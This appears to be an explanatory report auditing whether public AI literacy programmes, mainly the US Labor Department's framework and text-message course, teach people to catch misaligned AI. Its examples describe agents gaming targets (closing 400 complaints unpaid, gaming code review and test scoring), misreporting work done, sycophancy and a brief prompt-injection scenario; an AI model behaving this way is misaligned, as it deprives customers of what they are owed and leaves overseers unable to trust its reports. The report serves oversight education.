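# Whether mass AI education programmes teach people to notice and correct misaligned AI

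## What alignment and oversight mean, and how to look for them in a curriculum

A mass AI education programme is a publicly backed scheme to teach a large part of a population or workforce about artificial intelligence (AI). Four kinds are common. Short public courses take minutes or hours; the United States runs one by text message. Competence frameworks list what people should know and leave schools, colleges and employers to write the lessons. Legal duties, above all under the European Union's AI Act, lead companies to train staff who work with AI systems. Degrees in AI and computer science reach far fewer people, but many graduates go on to build and test the systems that other people use.

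Governments mostly justify this teaching on economic grounds. *The Department of Labor's Artificial Intelligence Literacy Framework* starts from the claim that every worker in every industry will need baseline AI literacy to succeed. AI literacy means the basic knowledge and skill needed to use and judge AI systems, though official definitions differ. The U.S. department's definition, quoted in Campus Technology's *U.S. Department of Labor Defines 5 Key Areas of AI Literacy* (2026), covers the competencies to "use and evaluate AI technologies responsibly" and focuses on generative AI, which produces text, images or audio.

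The content of these programmes might also matter for safety. More and more AI systems work as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as email, databases and payment systems, instead of only answering questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes a sharp rise in the use of agents during 2025 that continued into 2026. When an agent does something nobody wanted, the first person able to see it is often a clerk or accountant who works with it, rather than its developer. If millions of such people knew what to look for, they might notice more failures early.

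Mass AI education may fail to help people notice and correct misaligned AI for several reasons. A course may leave the subject out, or its graduates may notice no more than anyone else. The fault may not be visible to users, and a report of it may not reach anyone with the power to act. There is also a case for putting other measures first. Casper and Mindermann judge that established methods, such as monitoring and deliberate attempts to make a system fail before release, could probably have prevented some recent incidents. Developers and employers are responsible for that work. Public teaching could at best add another layer of defence, and whether it does depends first on what is taught.

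### Misaligned behaviour, error and misuse

Suppose a manager asks an AI agent to clear a backlog of 400 customer complaints by Friday, and gives it access to the complaints software, the refund system and outgoing mail. On Friday the dashboard shows no open complaints. The agent has closed all 400 and sent every customer a polite note, but it has paid no refunds and ordered no replacements, although it could have done both.

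An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its users or operators intended, which is different from lacking the knowledge or skill to do the task. In this case, the manager wanted the complaints settled, but the agent aimed to empty the list.

Casper and Mindermann point out that researchers define alignment in many ways, some of them incompatible. A common definition refers to a system's goals and values. But scientists do not yet know what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any, so much current research uses a simpler working definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". This definition also suits a training course, because behaviour is what workers can observe.

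It leaves open whose intention counts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as a propensity to act "in ways that conflict with human intentions, values, or norms", and adds that the humans may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. These groups can want different things. On Friday, a manager who cared only about the dashboard would have got what he wanted, but 400 customers would not. The definition used here refers to the intentions of users and operators, because they are the people mass programmes train.

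In an ordinary error, by contrast, the agent does the right job badly. It might try to pay a refund but misread the order number and send the wrong sum. It might also invent a returns deadline that the company never set, and a false statement presented as fact like this is usually called a hallucination. The term "malfunction" doesn't distinguish ordinary errors from misalignment, because Bengio and colleagues use it for any failure to operate as the developer or user intended, which includes both the wrong refund and the 400 empty closures.

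Misuse starts with the person using the AI. If the manager had told the agent to close the complaints unresolved to make the quarterly figures look better, the agent would have done what its user intended, and the manager would be at fault. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that future systems with general intelligence would carry a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse even if they were aligned, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. In a curriculum audit, lessons on scams, deepfakes and cheating therefore cannot count as lessons on what AI systems do when nobody intends harm, because they cover what people do with AI.

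The border between misalignment and error is harder to hold. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, draw it by knowledge. A misaligned system, in their terms, "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer", while a system that makes a mistake does not know where its actions lead. They stretch "knowingly" a long way. It covers any cause that lies within the system or its training, such as a flawed reward, and leaves out causes that lie in surroundings the system had no information about. (Their example of the latter is a joke about death, told to a user who happens to be at a funeral.)

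In the complaints example, the agent's behaviour counts as misaligned if its training rewarded it for every ticket closed, because the cause is then internal. If the agent relied on faulty refund software that displayed "paid" beside all 400 names, the closures were a mistake. The dashboard looks the same in both cases, and a clerk who opens ten closed tickets and finds ten unpaid customers cannot tell which happened. The clerk does not need to know the cause before reopening the tickets, but it matters afterwards. Repairing the refund software ends the second problem, whereas an agent trained to close tickets will probably do the same in the next queue. The definition used here is also wider than DeepMind's in one respect, because it requires only a departure from what users or operators intended, not harm.

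### Specification, evaluation, robustness and human oversight

Four subjects cover most of what someone would need to learn to prevent or catch the Friday result, and these are the subjects to look for in a curriculum.

Specification means stating what a system should do, through training rewards, rules or instructions. The term also covers the gap between that statement and what people meant. "Clear the backlog" has two readings, and the agent acted on the easier one, so the manager has to ask whether his instruction expressed what he meant. Shah and colleagues describe two ways a system can go wrong. In specification gaming, the stated target is flawed. For example, an agent rewarded for closing tickets learns to close tickets, whether or not it resolves the complaints. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns an unintended goal that happened to fit its training examples. An agent trained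 only on easy complaints, where closing the ticket and resolving the complaint always went together, could have learned either goal.

The same paper describes another hypothetical case, similar to the complaints one. A coding system is rewarded according to how many of its proposed changes go live. It learns to get changes approved rather than to write good code, so it writes tests that are easy to pass and takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to look. Real systems have done milder versions of this. Casper and Mindermann cite a documented case in which an AI system looked for weaknesses in how its programming work was scored and found solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems.

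Evaluation means testing a system systematically to learn what it does. Before handing over the live queue, the manager could have run the agent on a hundred old complaints with known outcomes and compared the refunds owed with the refunds paid. A careful tester would include a few complaints that no agent could settle, to see whether it reports failure or closes them anyway. Testing can continue after launch, and Bengio and colleagues count assessments both before and after deployment as evaluation. Carefully reading one of the agent's letters and finding it polite is not evaluation in this sense.

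A robust system keeps behaving as intended on unusual, changed or hostile inputs. The agent might settle ordinary complaints properly but close every one written in Polish without settling it. Or a customer might paste in a hidden line telling any AI reader to approve a full refund, a trick known as prompt injection. Bengio and colleagues distinguish robustness from reliability, which is consistent performance under the conditions a system was designed for. A month of good results on routine complaints is evidence of reliability, but very little evidence of robustness.

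Human oversight means people monitoring a system with the knowledge, time and authority to correct, overrule or stop it. They need all three. A junior clerk who notices the empty closures may not have the authority to pause the agent, and a supervisor who has that authority doesn't have enough time if she must review 400 closures in her last ten minutes on Friday.

Oversight is also the subject that a course can most easily reduce to a slogan. "Keep a human in the loop" usually means that a person approves actions before the system takes them. Casper and Mindermann argue that people can't approve every action an agent takes as its chains of actions grow longer. They recommend human decisions at chosen points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Singapore's official framework for agents, which they cite, lists four triggers for approval: high stakes, irreversible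 actions, outlier behaviour and limits that the user has set. Four hundred closures in an hour would require approval as outlier behaviour.

Too many requests for approval also weaken oversight. Two AI companies, Anthropic and Perplexity, told a US government consultation that people grow used to the prompts and start to approve without looking, a problem known as approval fatigue. Casper and Mindermann report that Anthropic's measurements of its own agents in use suggest that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt more often. So a course that teaches people to approve everything by hand may be teaching a habit that skilled users abandon. Skilled users seem to learn when to step in instead, which is harder to teach with slides.

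### Checking an answer and checking behaviour

Most of what a beginner learns about judging AI is output checking, which means deciding whether a single AI answer is accurate, complete and usable. The U.S. Department of Labor calls one of the five areas of its framework "Evaluate AI Outputs" and describes it as assessing results "for accuracy and relevance". This skill is useful for catching errors such as an invented returns deadline or a wrong sum.

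Output checking would not have caught the Friday result, because each of the 400 letters may be well written and free of false statements about the product. Finding the fault takes behaviour checking, which means judging whether a system did what someone asked of it, used only permitted means, and reported truthfully what it did. A clerk has to check the refund ledger, because a letter may say that a refund is on its way when the ledger shows none.

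*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) provides the best available measure of how many problems a successful result can hide. The researchers ran three models released in 2025 (GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3) as customer-service agents for a simulated airline and a simulated shop, with another model playing the customer. The usual score on this test depends mainly on whether the task ended in the right state, for instance with the correct booking in the database. For the runs that succeeded, the researchers also checked whether the agent had followed company policy, described that policy correctly, and given the customer data that matched what it had looked up. They checked, too, whether it had done what it said it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered direct questions.

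Between 27% and 78% of the successes, depending on the model and the setting, failed at least one of these checks. GPT-5 did best, but about a quarter of its successes still failed. In the shop, Mistral's success rate fell from 68% to 16% when only successes that passed every check were counted. Results were worse when models had to repeat a task. No model succeeded and passed every check on all four attempts for more than 24% of tasks. In one of GPT-5's recurring faults, which closely resembles the complaints example, the customer confirmed a change and the agent promised to make it but never issued the command.

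These percentages do not measure how often agents are misaligned. Some of the failures were arithmetic slips in refunds or made-up flight details, which look more like a lack of skill. The check also counts a small misstatement of policy the same as a forbidden refund. A language model did most of the judging, although the researchers read all 131 suspect airline cases and confirmed roughly 94%. The study does show how much people can miss if they inspect only the end result. Cao and colleagues could find the other failures only because they had the full record of each conversation, every command and the written policy.

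Workers often lack this kind of evidence, which is the main objection to teaching everyone to check an agent's behaviour. A customer-service clerk may see the letter but no log. Asking the agent to explain itself isn't enough either. Casper and Mindermann cite research from Anthropic suggesting that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect the process that led to its answer. The objection is strong for logs but weaker for ordinary records and complaints. Many people who can't read code can still check a ledger or a sent-mail folder, or take calls from customers asking where their money is, and a course could teach them to use these sources.

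### Scoring a curriculum

To find out whether a programme teaches any of this, an auditor must read it in a way that another person could repeat. The auditor first chooses a document, preferably one that learners use themselves, because a lesson text or quiz is better evidence than a press release. Online courses change without notice, so the auditor also records the date and version.

Next the auditor divides the document into units. The unit is a lesson or quiz item in a short course, a learning outcome in a framework, and a required course in a degree. Electives need separate treatment because a student can graduate without them. *Designing an Interdisciplinary Artificial Intelligence Curriculum for Engineering* (Schleiss, Manukjan and colleagues, 2025) maps a new German bachelor's programme against the skills it was supposed to teach, and leaves the programme's three elective modules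 out of the count.

Each unit then gets a score from 0 to 3 for each of the four subjects. A score of 0 means the subject is absent, 1 means it is mentioned, 2 means it is explained, and 3 means it is practised or tested.

| Subject | 1: mentioned | 2: explained | 3: practised or tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | "Give the AI a clear goal" | How an agent can meet a target and miss its purpose | Learners repair an instruction that an agent has exploited |
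| Evaluation | "AI systems need testing" | How to choose test cases and count failures | Learners run a system on cases with known answers |
| Robustness | "AI may fail on unusual inputs" | Why unfamiliar or hostile inputs cause failures | Learners try to make a system fail and record the results |
| Human oversight | "Keep a human in the loop" | When to step in, and why routine approval wears out | Learners must notice and stop a misbehaving agent |

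Two rules settle most of the doubtful cases. A lesson on writing prompts scores no more than 1 for specification unless it deals with the gap between the instruction and the intention. A lesson on checking a single answer scores 0 for evaluation, whatever its title, because it contains no systematic test. JD Supra's *Department of Labor Issues "AI Literacy" Framework for Workers, Employers, and Educators* lists, among the things workers should understand about AI, "how it can be properly overseen (by human users)". On the author's reading, that phrase alone scores 1 for human oversight because it mentions the subject without explaining how to oversee AI.

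Reporting how many units reached each level, along with the highest level reached and the wording that justifies it, is usually more informative than adding up the scores. In a total, nine passing mentions count the same as three practical exercises.

Two people should score the units independently before discussing them. Schleiss and colleagues had one researcher rate every module as covering a skill fully, partly or not at all. A second person with a different background rated part of the material, and the two discussed their differences. Discussion produces a better final score, but readers also want to know how much the coders disagreed beforehand. The percentage of units on which they agreed will overstate their reliability, because if most units deserve a 0, two people can agree most of the time without reading carefully.

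Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In an invented example, two coders have scored a 50-unit course for human oversight.

| Score | Coder A | Coder B | Units where both gave this score | Chance of both giving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
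| 0 | 40 | 40 | 37 | 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.6400 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0.12 × 0.10 = 0.0120 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.06 × 0.08 = 0.0048 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 42 | 0.6572 |

The coders agreed on 42 of 50 units, or 84%. But each gave 80% of the units a score of 0, so they would have agreed about 66% of the time even if they had assigned their scores at random. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.6572) / (1 − 0.6572), or about 0.53, which is conventionally called "moderate". The sensible response is to review the eight disputed units, tighten the rule that caused the disagreements and score a fresh sample.

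Kappa can be low despite high agreement when a subject is nearly absent, which will happen often in this field. Suppose each coder finds a single mention of robustness in the 50 units, but they pick different units. They agree on 96% of the course, yet kappa is slightly below zero. Both figures are correct, because the coders agree that the course has almost nothing on robustness but disagree about the only two units that might cover it. An auditor should therefore publish the raw counts along with kappa. The standard formula also treats the gap between scores of 0 and 3 as no worse than the gap between 0 and 1, while a weighted version can count larger gaps more heavily. Even a perfect kappa shows only that two people applied the rules the same way, since they may share a misreading.

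The author alone scored the curricula in later sections, so there is no kappa to show how closely different raters would agree. The scores are interpretations, and the wording each is based on appears beside it so that others can disagree.

### How an audit can mislead

A keyword search of a curriculum can return irrelevant material and miss relevant material. In corporate training, "aligning" AI tends to mean fitting it to a business goal. In education research, Schleiss and colleagues ask whether a curriculum aligns with a list of competencies, and Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris (2026), in *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education*, use the word for the links between technical content, social harms and job skills. A search for "alignment" would return both papers, though neither uses the word to refer to misaligned AI. It could also miss a good lesson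 on the complaints case that used none of the expected vocabulary. Zare and colleagues used keywords only to pick out candidate courses, then read the syllabuses, assignments and learning objectives by hand.

A language model can do the reading, but it may miscount. *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (2025) used one to analyse syllabuses and found that it struggled with simple counts, and even reported more syllabuses than the collection held. The researchers checked the numbers by hand. Newer models may well count better, but the check takes little effort, and skipping it would be inconsistent in an audit of whether people supervise AI properly.

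Titles can also mislead. The German engineering degree has a required module called "AI-based Monitoring and Control of Technical Systems", which is about using AI to monitor machines, not about people overseeing AI. A course called "AI Ethics" could be anything from a semester on fairness in lending to a week of case studies on runaway agents. A topic on the syllabus may also not count towards the marks. In the six courses that Zare and colleagues mapped in depth, workplace skills such as critical evaluation appeared often, but mostly by implication, and teachers seldom assessed them explicitly. Six courses are too few to generalise from, but they show why the scale keeps its top score for what learners practise or are tested on.

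Frameworks cause the most confusion, because governments announce them much as they announce courses. The U.S. Department of Labor (2026) sent its framework to state agencies, community colleges and other training bodies on 13 February 2026 as "voluntary guidance" and "a resource for program design", so a college can adopt all of it or none. A high score for a framework is therefore no evidence that anyone has been taught the subject, and a college could build an excellent course on a framework that covers little of it.

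Schleiss and colleagues adopt education researchers' distinction between the intended curriculum, which is the one on paper, the implemented curriculum, which is what teachers do with it, and the attained curriculum, which is what learners take away. An audit of published documents covers only the intended curriculum. A lecturer may spend an hour on reward gaming that the syllabus never mentions, or run out of time before the week on oversight. Interviews and classroom visits would show some of what is actually taught. Finding out whether learners then catch more faults requires experiments, since even careful scoring cannot show this.

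## The US Labor Department's framework and text-message course

In February 2026 the U.S. Department of Labor published a framework of what it thinks every worker should know about AI, and in March it launched a text-message course based on it. An auditor can therefore compare the course with the framework.

### The framework and its 25 examples

In August 2025 the U.S. Department of Labor encouraged state and local agencies to spend federal training money on AI skills and gave them a preliminary list of topics. It then expanded that list into the February version of the framework.

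The department acknowledges that AI includes older rule-based systems and image-recognition software, but it focuses on generative AI because it says that is what many people now mean by the term. It also distinguishes baseline literacy from advanced skills "such as managing and building AI systems", which only some roles will need. AI agents make that distinction hard to maintain. If an employer assigns refund requests to an agent, the clerk who used to process them now manages an AI system.

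The content is divided into five areas, each with five examples. "Understand AI Principles" covers the statistical patterns behind AI output, the types of material AI can handle, the difference between training a model and using it, hallucinations, and "human design and oversight". "Explore AI Uses" ranges from drafting documents to making forecasts that support a decision. Its closest example to agent use is automating data entry and organising schedules.

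"Direct AI Effectively" is about writing clear, specific prompts (the instructions a user types), supplying background and data, and following up. "Evaluate AI Outputs" covers how workers should check facts, completeness and logic, judge whether the output suits its purpose, and apply their own expertise. "Use AI Responsibly" deals with sensitive information, workplace rules, misuse, riskier settings and accountability.

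On the author's reading, the 25 examples score as follows.

| Subject | Highest score | Examples above 0 | Wording behind the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1 | 6 | "adjust their approach accordingly to avoid ambiguity" |
| Evaluation | 0 | 0 | None |
| Robustness | 0 | 0 | None |
| Human oversight | 1 | 3 | "understand where human judgment is still essential" |

Four of the six specification examples are advice on wording a request. Another is that people choose an AI system's goals, and the last is about whether outputs "achieve the desired goal". That last example comes closest to distinguishing an instruction from its purpose, but the department doesn't explain how a system could follow an instruction without achieving its purpose.

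The framework scores 0 on evaluation because the five examples in the area apparently named after it each concern a single output. Under AI principles, workers learn that the same input can produce different outputs, so one good answer is weak evidence about the next. A lesson on testing could start from this fact. The department also suggests that workers try AI on routine tasks and compare the results with their usual approach. This would be a simple evaluation if workers used a fixed set of cases and counted the failures.

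The score for human oversight depends partly on the heading "Human design and oversight", which is one of the five examples under AI principles. The department therefore presents oversight as something to understand about AI. The text beneath the heading doesn't cover how to monitor a system or when to stop one. In the other two examples that score 1, the department tells workers to apply more scrutiny when stakes are high and to review AI responses before treating them as final.

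The framework also tells workers to "know how to report issues", at the end of a sentence about people who use AI for plagiarism, impersonation or harm. A worker trained on it would know to report a colleague who faked a customer's voice, but might not think to report an AI agent that closed 400 complaints without paying anyone. The author scored this example 0 for oversight. A more generous coder could give it 1, because "issues" is a broad word, but that would not change the highest score.

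A list of topics can hardly earn a 3, since nobody practises anything by reading it. The department does tell course designers to include practice, and hands-on use is the first of its seven principles for delivering training. Its suggested exercises include working with badly written prompts and comparing AI work with human work. None has a learner catch a system doing the wrong thing. (One principle does mention training managers in "team oversight", but that means supervising people.)

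The law firm Fisher Phillips points out in *Labor Department Shows Employers How to Boost AI Literacy for Workers* (2026) that the framework also doesn't discuss worker protections or safeguards against discrimination.

### Seven lessons by text message

The Department of Labor launched "Make America AI-Ready" on 24 March 2026. Anyone who texts READY to 20202 receives a lesson of about ten minutes each day for a week. The department chose text messages so that people without a laptop or reliable internet access could take part.

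*Make America AI Ready*, an analysis by Castleman, Hafferty and colleagues published by Princeton University, reproduces all seven lessons and their quizzes. Reporters who took or reviewed the course quote a few lines missing from that copy, but their accounts otherwise match it closely.

Lesson 1 introduces AI through route planners, film recommendations and predictive text, and reduces it to the slogan "PATTERNS IN, PREDICTIONS OUT". It warns that AI can sound confident while being wrong. GovCIO Media & Research's *DOL’s AI-Ready Initiative Gains Early Traction with Nationwide Rollout* reports that the course also tells learners to think "less sci-fi robot plotting for world domination" and more of a smart assistant. That joke is the course's only reference to an AI system with aims of its own.

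Lesson 2 describes how AI learns in three steps: study, predict and improve. It introduces hallucinations and explains that AI picks up people's biases and outdated information. It compares an AI system to an out-of-date satnav that directs the driver into a lake.

The next two lessons are about prompts. Lesson 3 compares a vague prompt to ordering "food", which may get you a raw turnip, and a specific prompt to ordering a pepperoni pizza. Lesson 4 divides a good prompt into a goal, context and a description of the result. Its example is a contractor who causes chaos when the customer says "fix my house" but does well when the customer specifies the broken tile, the matching colour and the budget.

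Lesson 5 describes five roles for AI, from productivity helper to decision support, and lists tools for them. It attributes 80% of the work to AI and the other 20% to the user's personality and judgment. It also teaches that the user's judgment matters more as the stakes rise.

Lesson 6 gives a four-point checklist for AI output: accuracy, completeness, relevance and soundness. It also covers fake images and outdated information. Lesson 7 teaches learners to protect private information, verify before acting, use their judgment and remain responsible for the work. It matches the amount of checking to the stakes, with little for a meal plan and a lot for legal advice. In the final challenge, learners ask an AI tool for a plan to use AI more.

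The reproduced text has 21 quiz items. The author sorted them by what a learner has to know to choose the right answer.

| Subject of the item | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Writing prompts and adding context | 8 | A friend got "useless junk" because the prompt was too vague |
| Why AI gives wrong answers | 3 | A recommended restaurant closed after the AI's training ended |
| Checking an answer | 3 | The next step after a detailed response is to check the facts |
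| What generative AI is and does | 2 | Drafting an email is generative AI; counting steps is not |
| Dividing work between person and AI | 2 | A business owner adds personal details to a generic draft |
| Responsibility | 1 | A worker who submits an unread report answers for its false statistic |
| Privacy | 1 | Social Security numbers stay out of AI tools |
| Opinion poll | 1 | Which role would you give an AI assistant first? |

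Some items could fit more than one category. For example, the author counted a question about medical advice as checking, though it is also about who should make the decision. Prompting would still be by far the largest subject under any reasonable sorting. Only the three items on wrong answers are about the system's own conduct, and all three explain a false or outdated statement. No item covers whether a system carried out a task, used permitted means or reported truthfully what it had done.

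The seven lessons and 21 quiz items make 28 units, which the author scored on the same scale as the framework.

| Subject | Highest score | Units above 0 | Wording behind the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1 | 15 | "Clearer instructions produce more useful results" |
| Evaluation | 0 | 0 | None |
| Robustness | 1 | 3 | "It reflects the world it was trained on" |
| Human oversight | 1 | 6 | "Match your caution to the consequences" |

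The specification score is the most debatable. Lesson 4 says a good prompt will save the user ten "that's not what I meant" follow-ups, which acknowledges that an instruction can fail to convey what the user intended. However, the lesson attributes this failure to missing detail, which the user should supply. It doesn't cover a system that follows a clear instruction in a way the user would reject. A more generous reading of the contractor example could justify a 2.

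The robustness score, by contrast, is generous. The course's example of a closed restaurant shows that AI can fail when the world changes, but stale information is a narrow part of robustness, and the course never covers unusual or hostile inputs. On human oversight, Lesson 7 teaches people when to examine an answer more closely, but the course doesn't mention approval fatigue or interrupting a system while it is working.

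### Failure as a bad guess

The course's main explanation for AI failure appears in Lesson 1: "AI isn’t lying; it’s guessing, and sometimes the guess is bad." This is a good explanation for a beginner using a chatbot because it accounts for invented statistics, non-existent sources and the confident tone of both. Someone who remembered it would have a fair chance of questioning the returns deadline that the complaints agent might have made up.

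The course works less well for systems that learned the wrong target. Lesson 2 states that AI "is rewarded for correct answers and learns from mistakes". The next sentence reads, "When you like a response, it learns that approach worked." Rewarding correct answers encourages accuracy, but rewarding answers people like may teach a system to please them, and people often like to hear that they are right. The course gives learners no hint that these two rewards can conflict.

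That conflict produces sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users and confirm their assumptions. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas took the whole course, and its review, *Can the Department of Labor's AI Readiness Course Make America AI Ready?*, calls the omission of sycophancy possibly the most notable gap. The firm's concern is practical, since people who use AI for a second opinion need to know that it may not be neutral. One more sentence in Lesson 2 would have filled the gap and given beginners their first real example of a specification problem.

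The explanation also rules out other kinds of failure. The quiz's correct answer for why AI confidently states something false is that it is guessing "but it doesn’t know that". This accurately describes many hallucinations, but DeepMind's definition of misalignment depends on whether a system knows where its actions lead. A learner who applies the quiz answer to every failure will treat them all as honest mistakes. GPT-5's recurring failure to make the changes it had promised customers doesn't fit that account well. GPT-5 wasn't missing any fact about the outside world, and the way to catch the fault was to compare the promise with the booking.

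Lesson 3 puts much of the remaining blame on the user. It includes the line "Better results are completely in your control", and in a quiz question about a friend who gets junk from an AI tool, the correct answer is that the prompt was probably too vague. Vague prompts often are the cause, and the manager who wrote "clear the backlog" could have added that every customer owed money should receive it. But if the agent had been trained to close tickets, a better instruction might have changed little. A manager who had taken the course would probably rewrite the prompt and try again, and might never report the problem with the agent.

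Some of what the course teaches could still help with agents. The checklist in Lesson 6 tells learners to compare the response with the prompt and check that it covers everything they wanted. A clerk who applied that to the message "All 400 complaints resolved" might check the refund ledger. She would have to make that connection herself, because the AI in the lessons produces text, pictures and plans but never pays a bill or changes a booking. A later section covers experiments on how far people carry a habit from a short lesson into new situations.

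### The case for a simple first course

The course takes about 70 minutes and has to suit people who have never used a chatbot. The department designed it for Americans who may be "a little fearful of or unsure about AI", according to Axios' *Labor Department launches AI literacy course*. A first lesson on AI systems that cheat on their tests could easily put these people off. They would then miss the advice on checking facts and be no better at supervising the AI that their employers introduce anyway.

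A course probably has to teach first that a fluent answer can be false, because someone who believes that AI knows everything has no reason to check what an agent did. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington Bothell, told NPR that a course this size can achieve only a limited amount. He called it "a nice little course in general" but "a little too rosy" in places (Michigan Public, *The Labor Department wants to teach you to use AI more*, 2026).

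These are good reasons to leave out reward functions and the theory of alignment. They don't explain why agents are left out too, because the idea a beginner needs is simple and not especially frightening. A quiz item in the existing style might read: "You ask AI to cancel your gym membership. It says 'Done!' What should you do?" The right answer would be to look for the gym's confirmation. Two of the seven days already cover prompting, so the department could add such an item without making the course longer.

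Challenger, Gray & Christmas also question the course's simplicity, because it tells learners to use their judgment but does little to build it. They expect people who already think critically to benefit most. They recommend the course as a common starting point that employers should follow with training for particular roles and practice with the tools people will use at work.

### What the Princeton analysis found

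Castleman and colleagues are mostly positive. They praise the text-message format and the honesty about AI's limits, and highlight two themes. The first, which learners hear repeatedly, is that they must check AI output, including pictures, video and audio. The second is that whoever uses AI is responsible for the result, as in the quiz item about the unread report. Both themes support output checking. The second would also help with agents, because people who expect to be held responsible for a result have a reason to check how it was produced.

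Castleman and colleagues' most serious criticism concerns privacy. On the last day, learners read that they should never share medical records, confidential work data or details of their income, after several days of encouragement to share personal information. Day 4 recommends pasting in a résumé and monthly expenses as a "power move", and Day 5 treats medical symptoms as a reasonable thing to ask about. Castleman and colleagues add that Day 6 tells users to share their address, although the version they reproduce asks only for "[your area]". Days 4 and 5 still contradict the last day's advice.

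They would move the privacy lesson forward and replace "never share" with a basic account of what can go wrong. They list prompt injection among the dangers. Covering it would have been a natural way to bring hostile inputs into the course and would have raised the robustness score.

Castleman and colleagues also object that each quiz question has one obviously correct answer and that several of the alternatives are absurd. For example, one wrong option for why AI makes false statements is that "AI likes making things up to test you". When the team submitted right and wrong answers, the course sent similar or identical replies. They accept that asking a question before teaching the answer can improve memory, so the quizzes may still help people learn. But the quizzes are a weak test, because a learner with common sense could pass most of them without reading the lessons.

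The analysis also finds very little about work in the course, which is odd given that a labour department produced it. The lessons present AI as a tool for workers and largely leave out how employers use it to hire, monitor and dismiss them. Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, makes a similar complaint. Michigan Public reports that she called it "kind of misleading at best" to tell trainees that the big danger is failing to check facts. She points to the danger from managers, who may demand unrealistic output or use workers to train their replacements.

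The critics agree that checking facts isn't enough, but mostly for reasons unrelated to misaligned AI. Castleman and colleagues want a follow-up course to cover bias, surveillance, the power of large technology companies and more of the mathematics behind AI. They don't ask for lessons on supervising agents. Of the reviewers here, only Challenger, Gray & Christmas fault the course for leaving out a way that AI systems themselves behave badly.

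### Who wrote the course

It is unclear who wrote the course. The department's announcement describes a partnership with Arist, a company that sells training by text message. Taylor Stockton, the department's chief innovation officer, told NPR that the department developed the content and that Arist delivered it for free, without a contracting process. In its own announcement, Arist lists "AI-powered course creation" among its contributions to the programme. Both accounts could be true if department staff wrote the lessons with Arist's software, but neither party has explained how the lessons were written.

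Castleman and colleagues suspected that AI had written at least part of the text. One of them ran selected passages through Pangram, an AI-writing detector, and the result suggested that the passages were entirely AI-generated. The team reports this "without putting too much stock in that", which seems right, since a detector's result on a few passages cannot establish who wrote a course. They add that if someone had used AI to generate each lesson separately, that would explain the abrupt changes in terminology and the conflicting privacy advice. But human writers who never read each other's lessons could produce the same faults.

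They object to using AI to write a course only when it isn't disclosed. Whoever wrote the text, people didn't review it carefully. The correct answer to a quiz question about a small business owner mentions "the bakery's unique voice", although no bakery has been mentioned. Michigan Public found that Lesson 5 lists Datawrapper as an AI tool, though its makers told NPR that it doesn't use AI. The course also links to a video suggesting that people ask a chatbot whether a foraged mushroom is safe to eat, which is hard to reconcile with Lesson 7's advice on high-stakes situations.

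### Enrolment, results and revisions

The department has released favourable comments but no figures for enrolment or completion. About a week after the launch, Stockton told GovCIO Media & Research that people of all ages were using the course and that the department had received "tremendous positive feedback". State agencies have helped to publicise the course. California's Employment Development Department (EDD), for example, announced it on 3 April in *DOL Free Artificial Intelligence Literacy Course* (2026).

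Arist claims that daily short lessons achieve eight times the completion rate of traditional online courses. It made this claim about its method in general when the course was launching, so the figure cannot come from the course. The company also advertises real-time analytics as part of the programme, so it presumably has completion figures it could publish.

The only reported outcome concerns how much people use AI. Michael Ioffe, Arist's chief executive, said at a conference in late March that early data showed the course "very, very meaningfully increases AI usage". The course also ends by asking learners how often they use AI tools, and it challenges anyone who answers "occasionally" to find a routine task for AI that week, Michigan Public reports. More use could give people the experience to spot faults, but it could equally lead them to accept more faulty output. Asking how often they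 use AI cannot show which is happening.

A better measure would cost little. Before the first lesson and after the last, the department could text learners two short AI answers, one with a deliberate error and one without. The correct answer is needed because a course that only made people suspicious would lead them to reject both. A second test could pair an AI agent's report of its work with a record of what it did, which would show whether learners also check an AI's behaviour.

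The department promised to update the framework regularly as technology and the labour market change. It still lists as "Active" the February notice that introduced the framework, *Training and Employment Notice No. 07-25*, and has announced no revised edition of the framework or the course. Its attention seems to have moved to schools. In July 2026 Keith Sonderling, then acting labour secretary, told senators that the department was developing an AI curriculum for American students with the National Science Foundation and the Department of Education (FedScoop, *Labor Department eyes AI curriculum akin to China’s teachings*, 2026). His model was China's teaching of AI to young children. He planned to keep the material current with information from technology companies, gathered through an AI workforce hub that the department had not yet launched.

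## National courses in Britain, Canada, Singapore and elsewhere

The British government wrote a standard and left the courses to technology companies, whereas the US Labor Department put its name to a single course. Britain's programme, AI Skills Boost, began in June 2025 and aimed to train 7.5 million workers by 2030. The *AI Skills Boost explainer* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gives the current target as 10 million. Canada and Singapore launched national schemes in September 2026, Canada's through a research institute and Singapore's through about 30 training providers.

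### Britain's target, courses and badge

The UK government's *Free AI training for all* (January 2026) calls AI Skills Boost the biggest targeted training programme since Harold Wilson started the Open University. Ministers want Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country, and they cite research in which only 21% of workers felt confident using AI at work. DSIT's *AI Skills Boost* (2026) estimates that if training raised the output of 10 million workers, nearly a third of the British workforce, by 1%, the gain would exceed £7.5 billion a year, though DSIT calls this figure highly uncertain. The estimate does not include what those workers might save by catching an AI system's mistakes, or lose by missing them.

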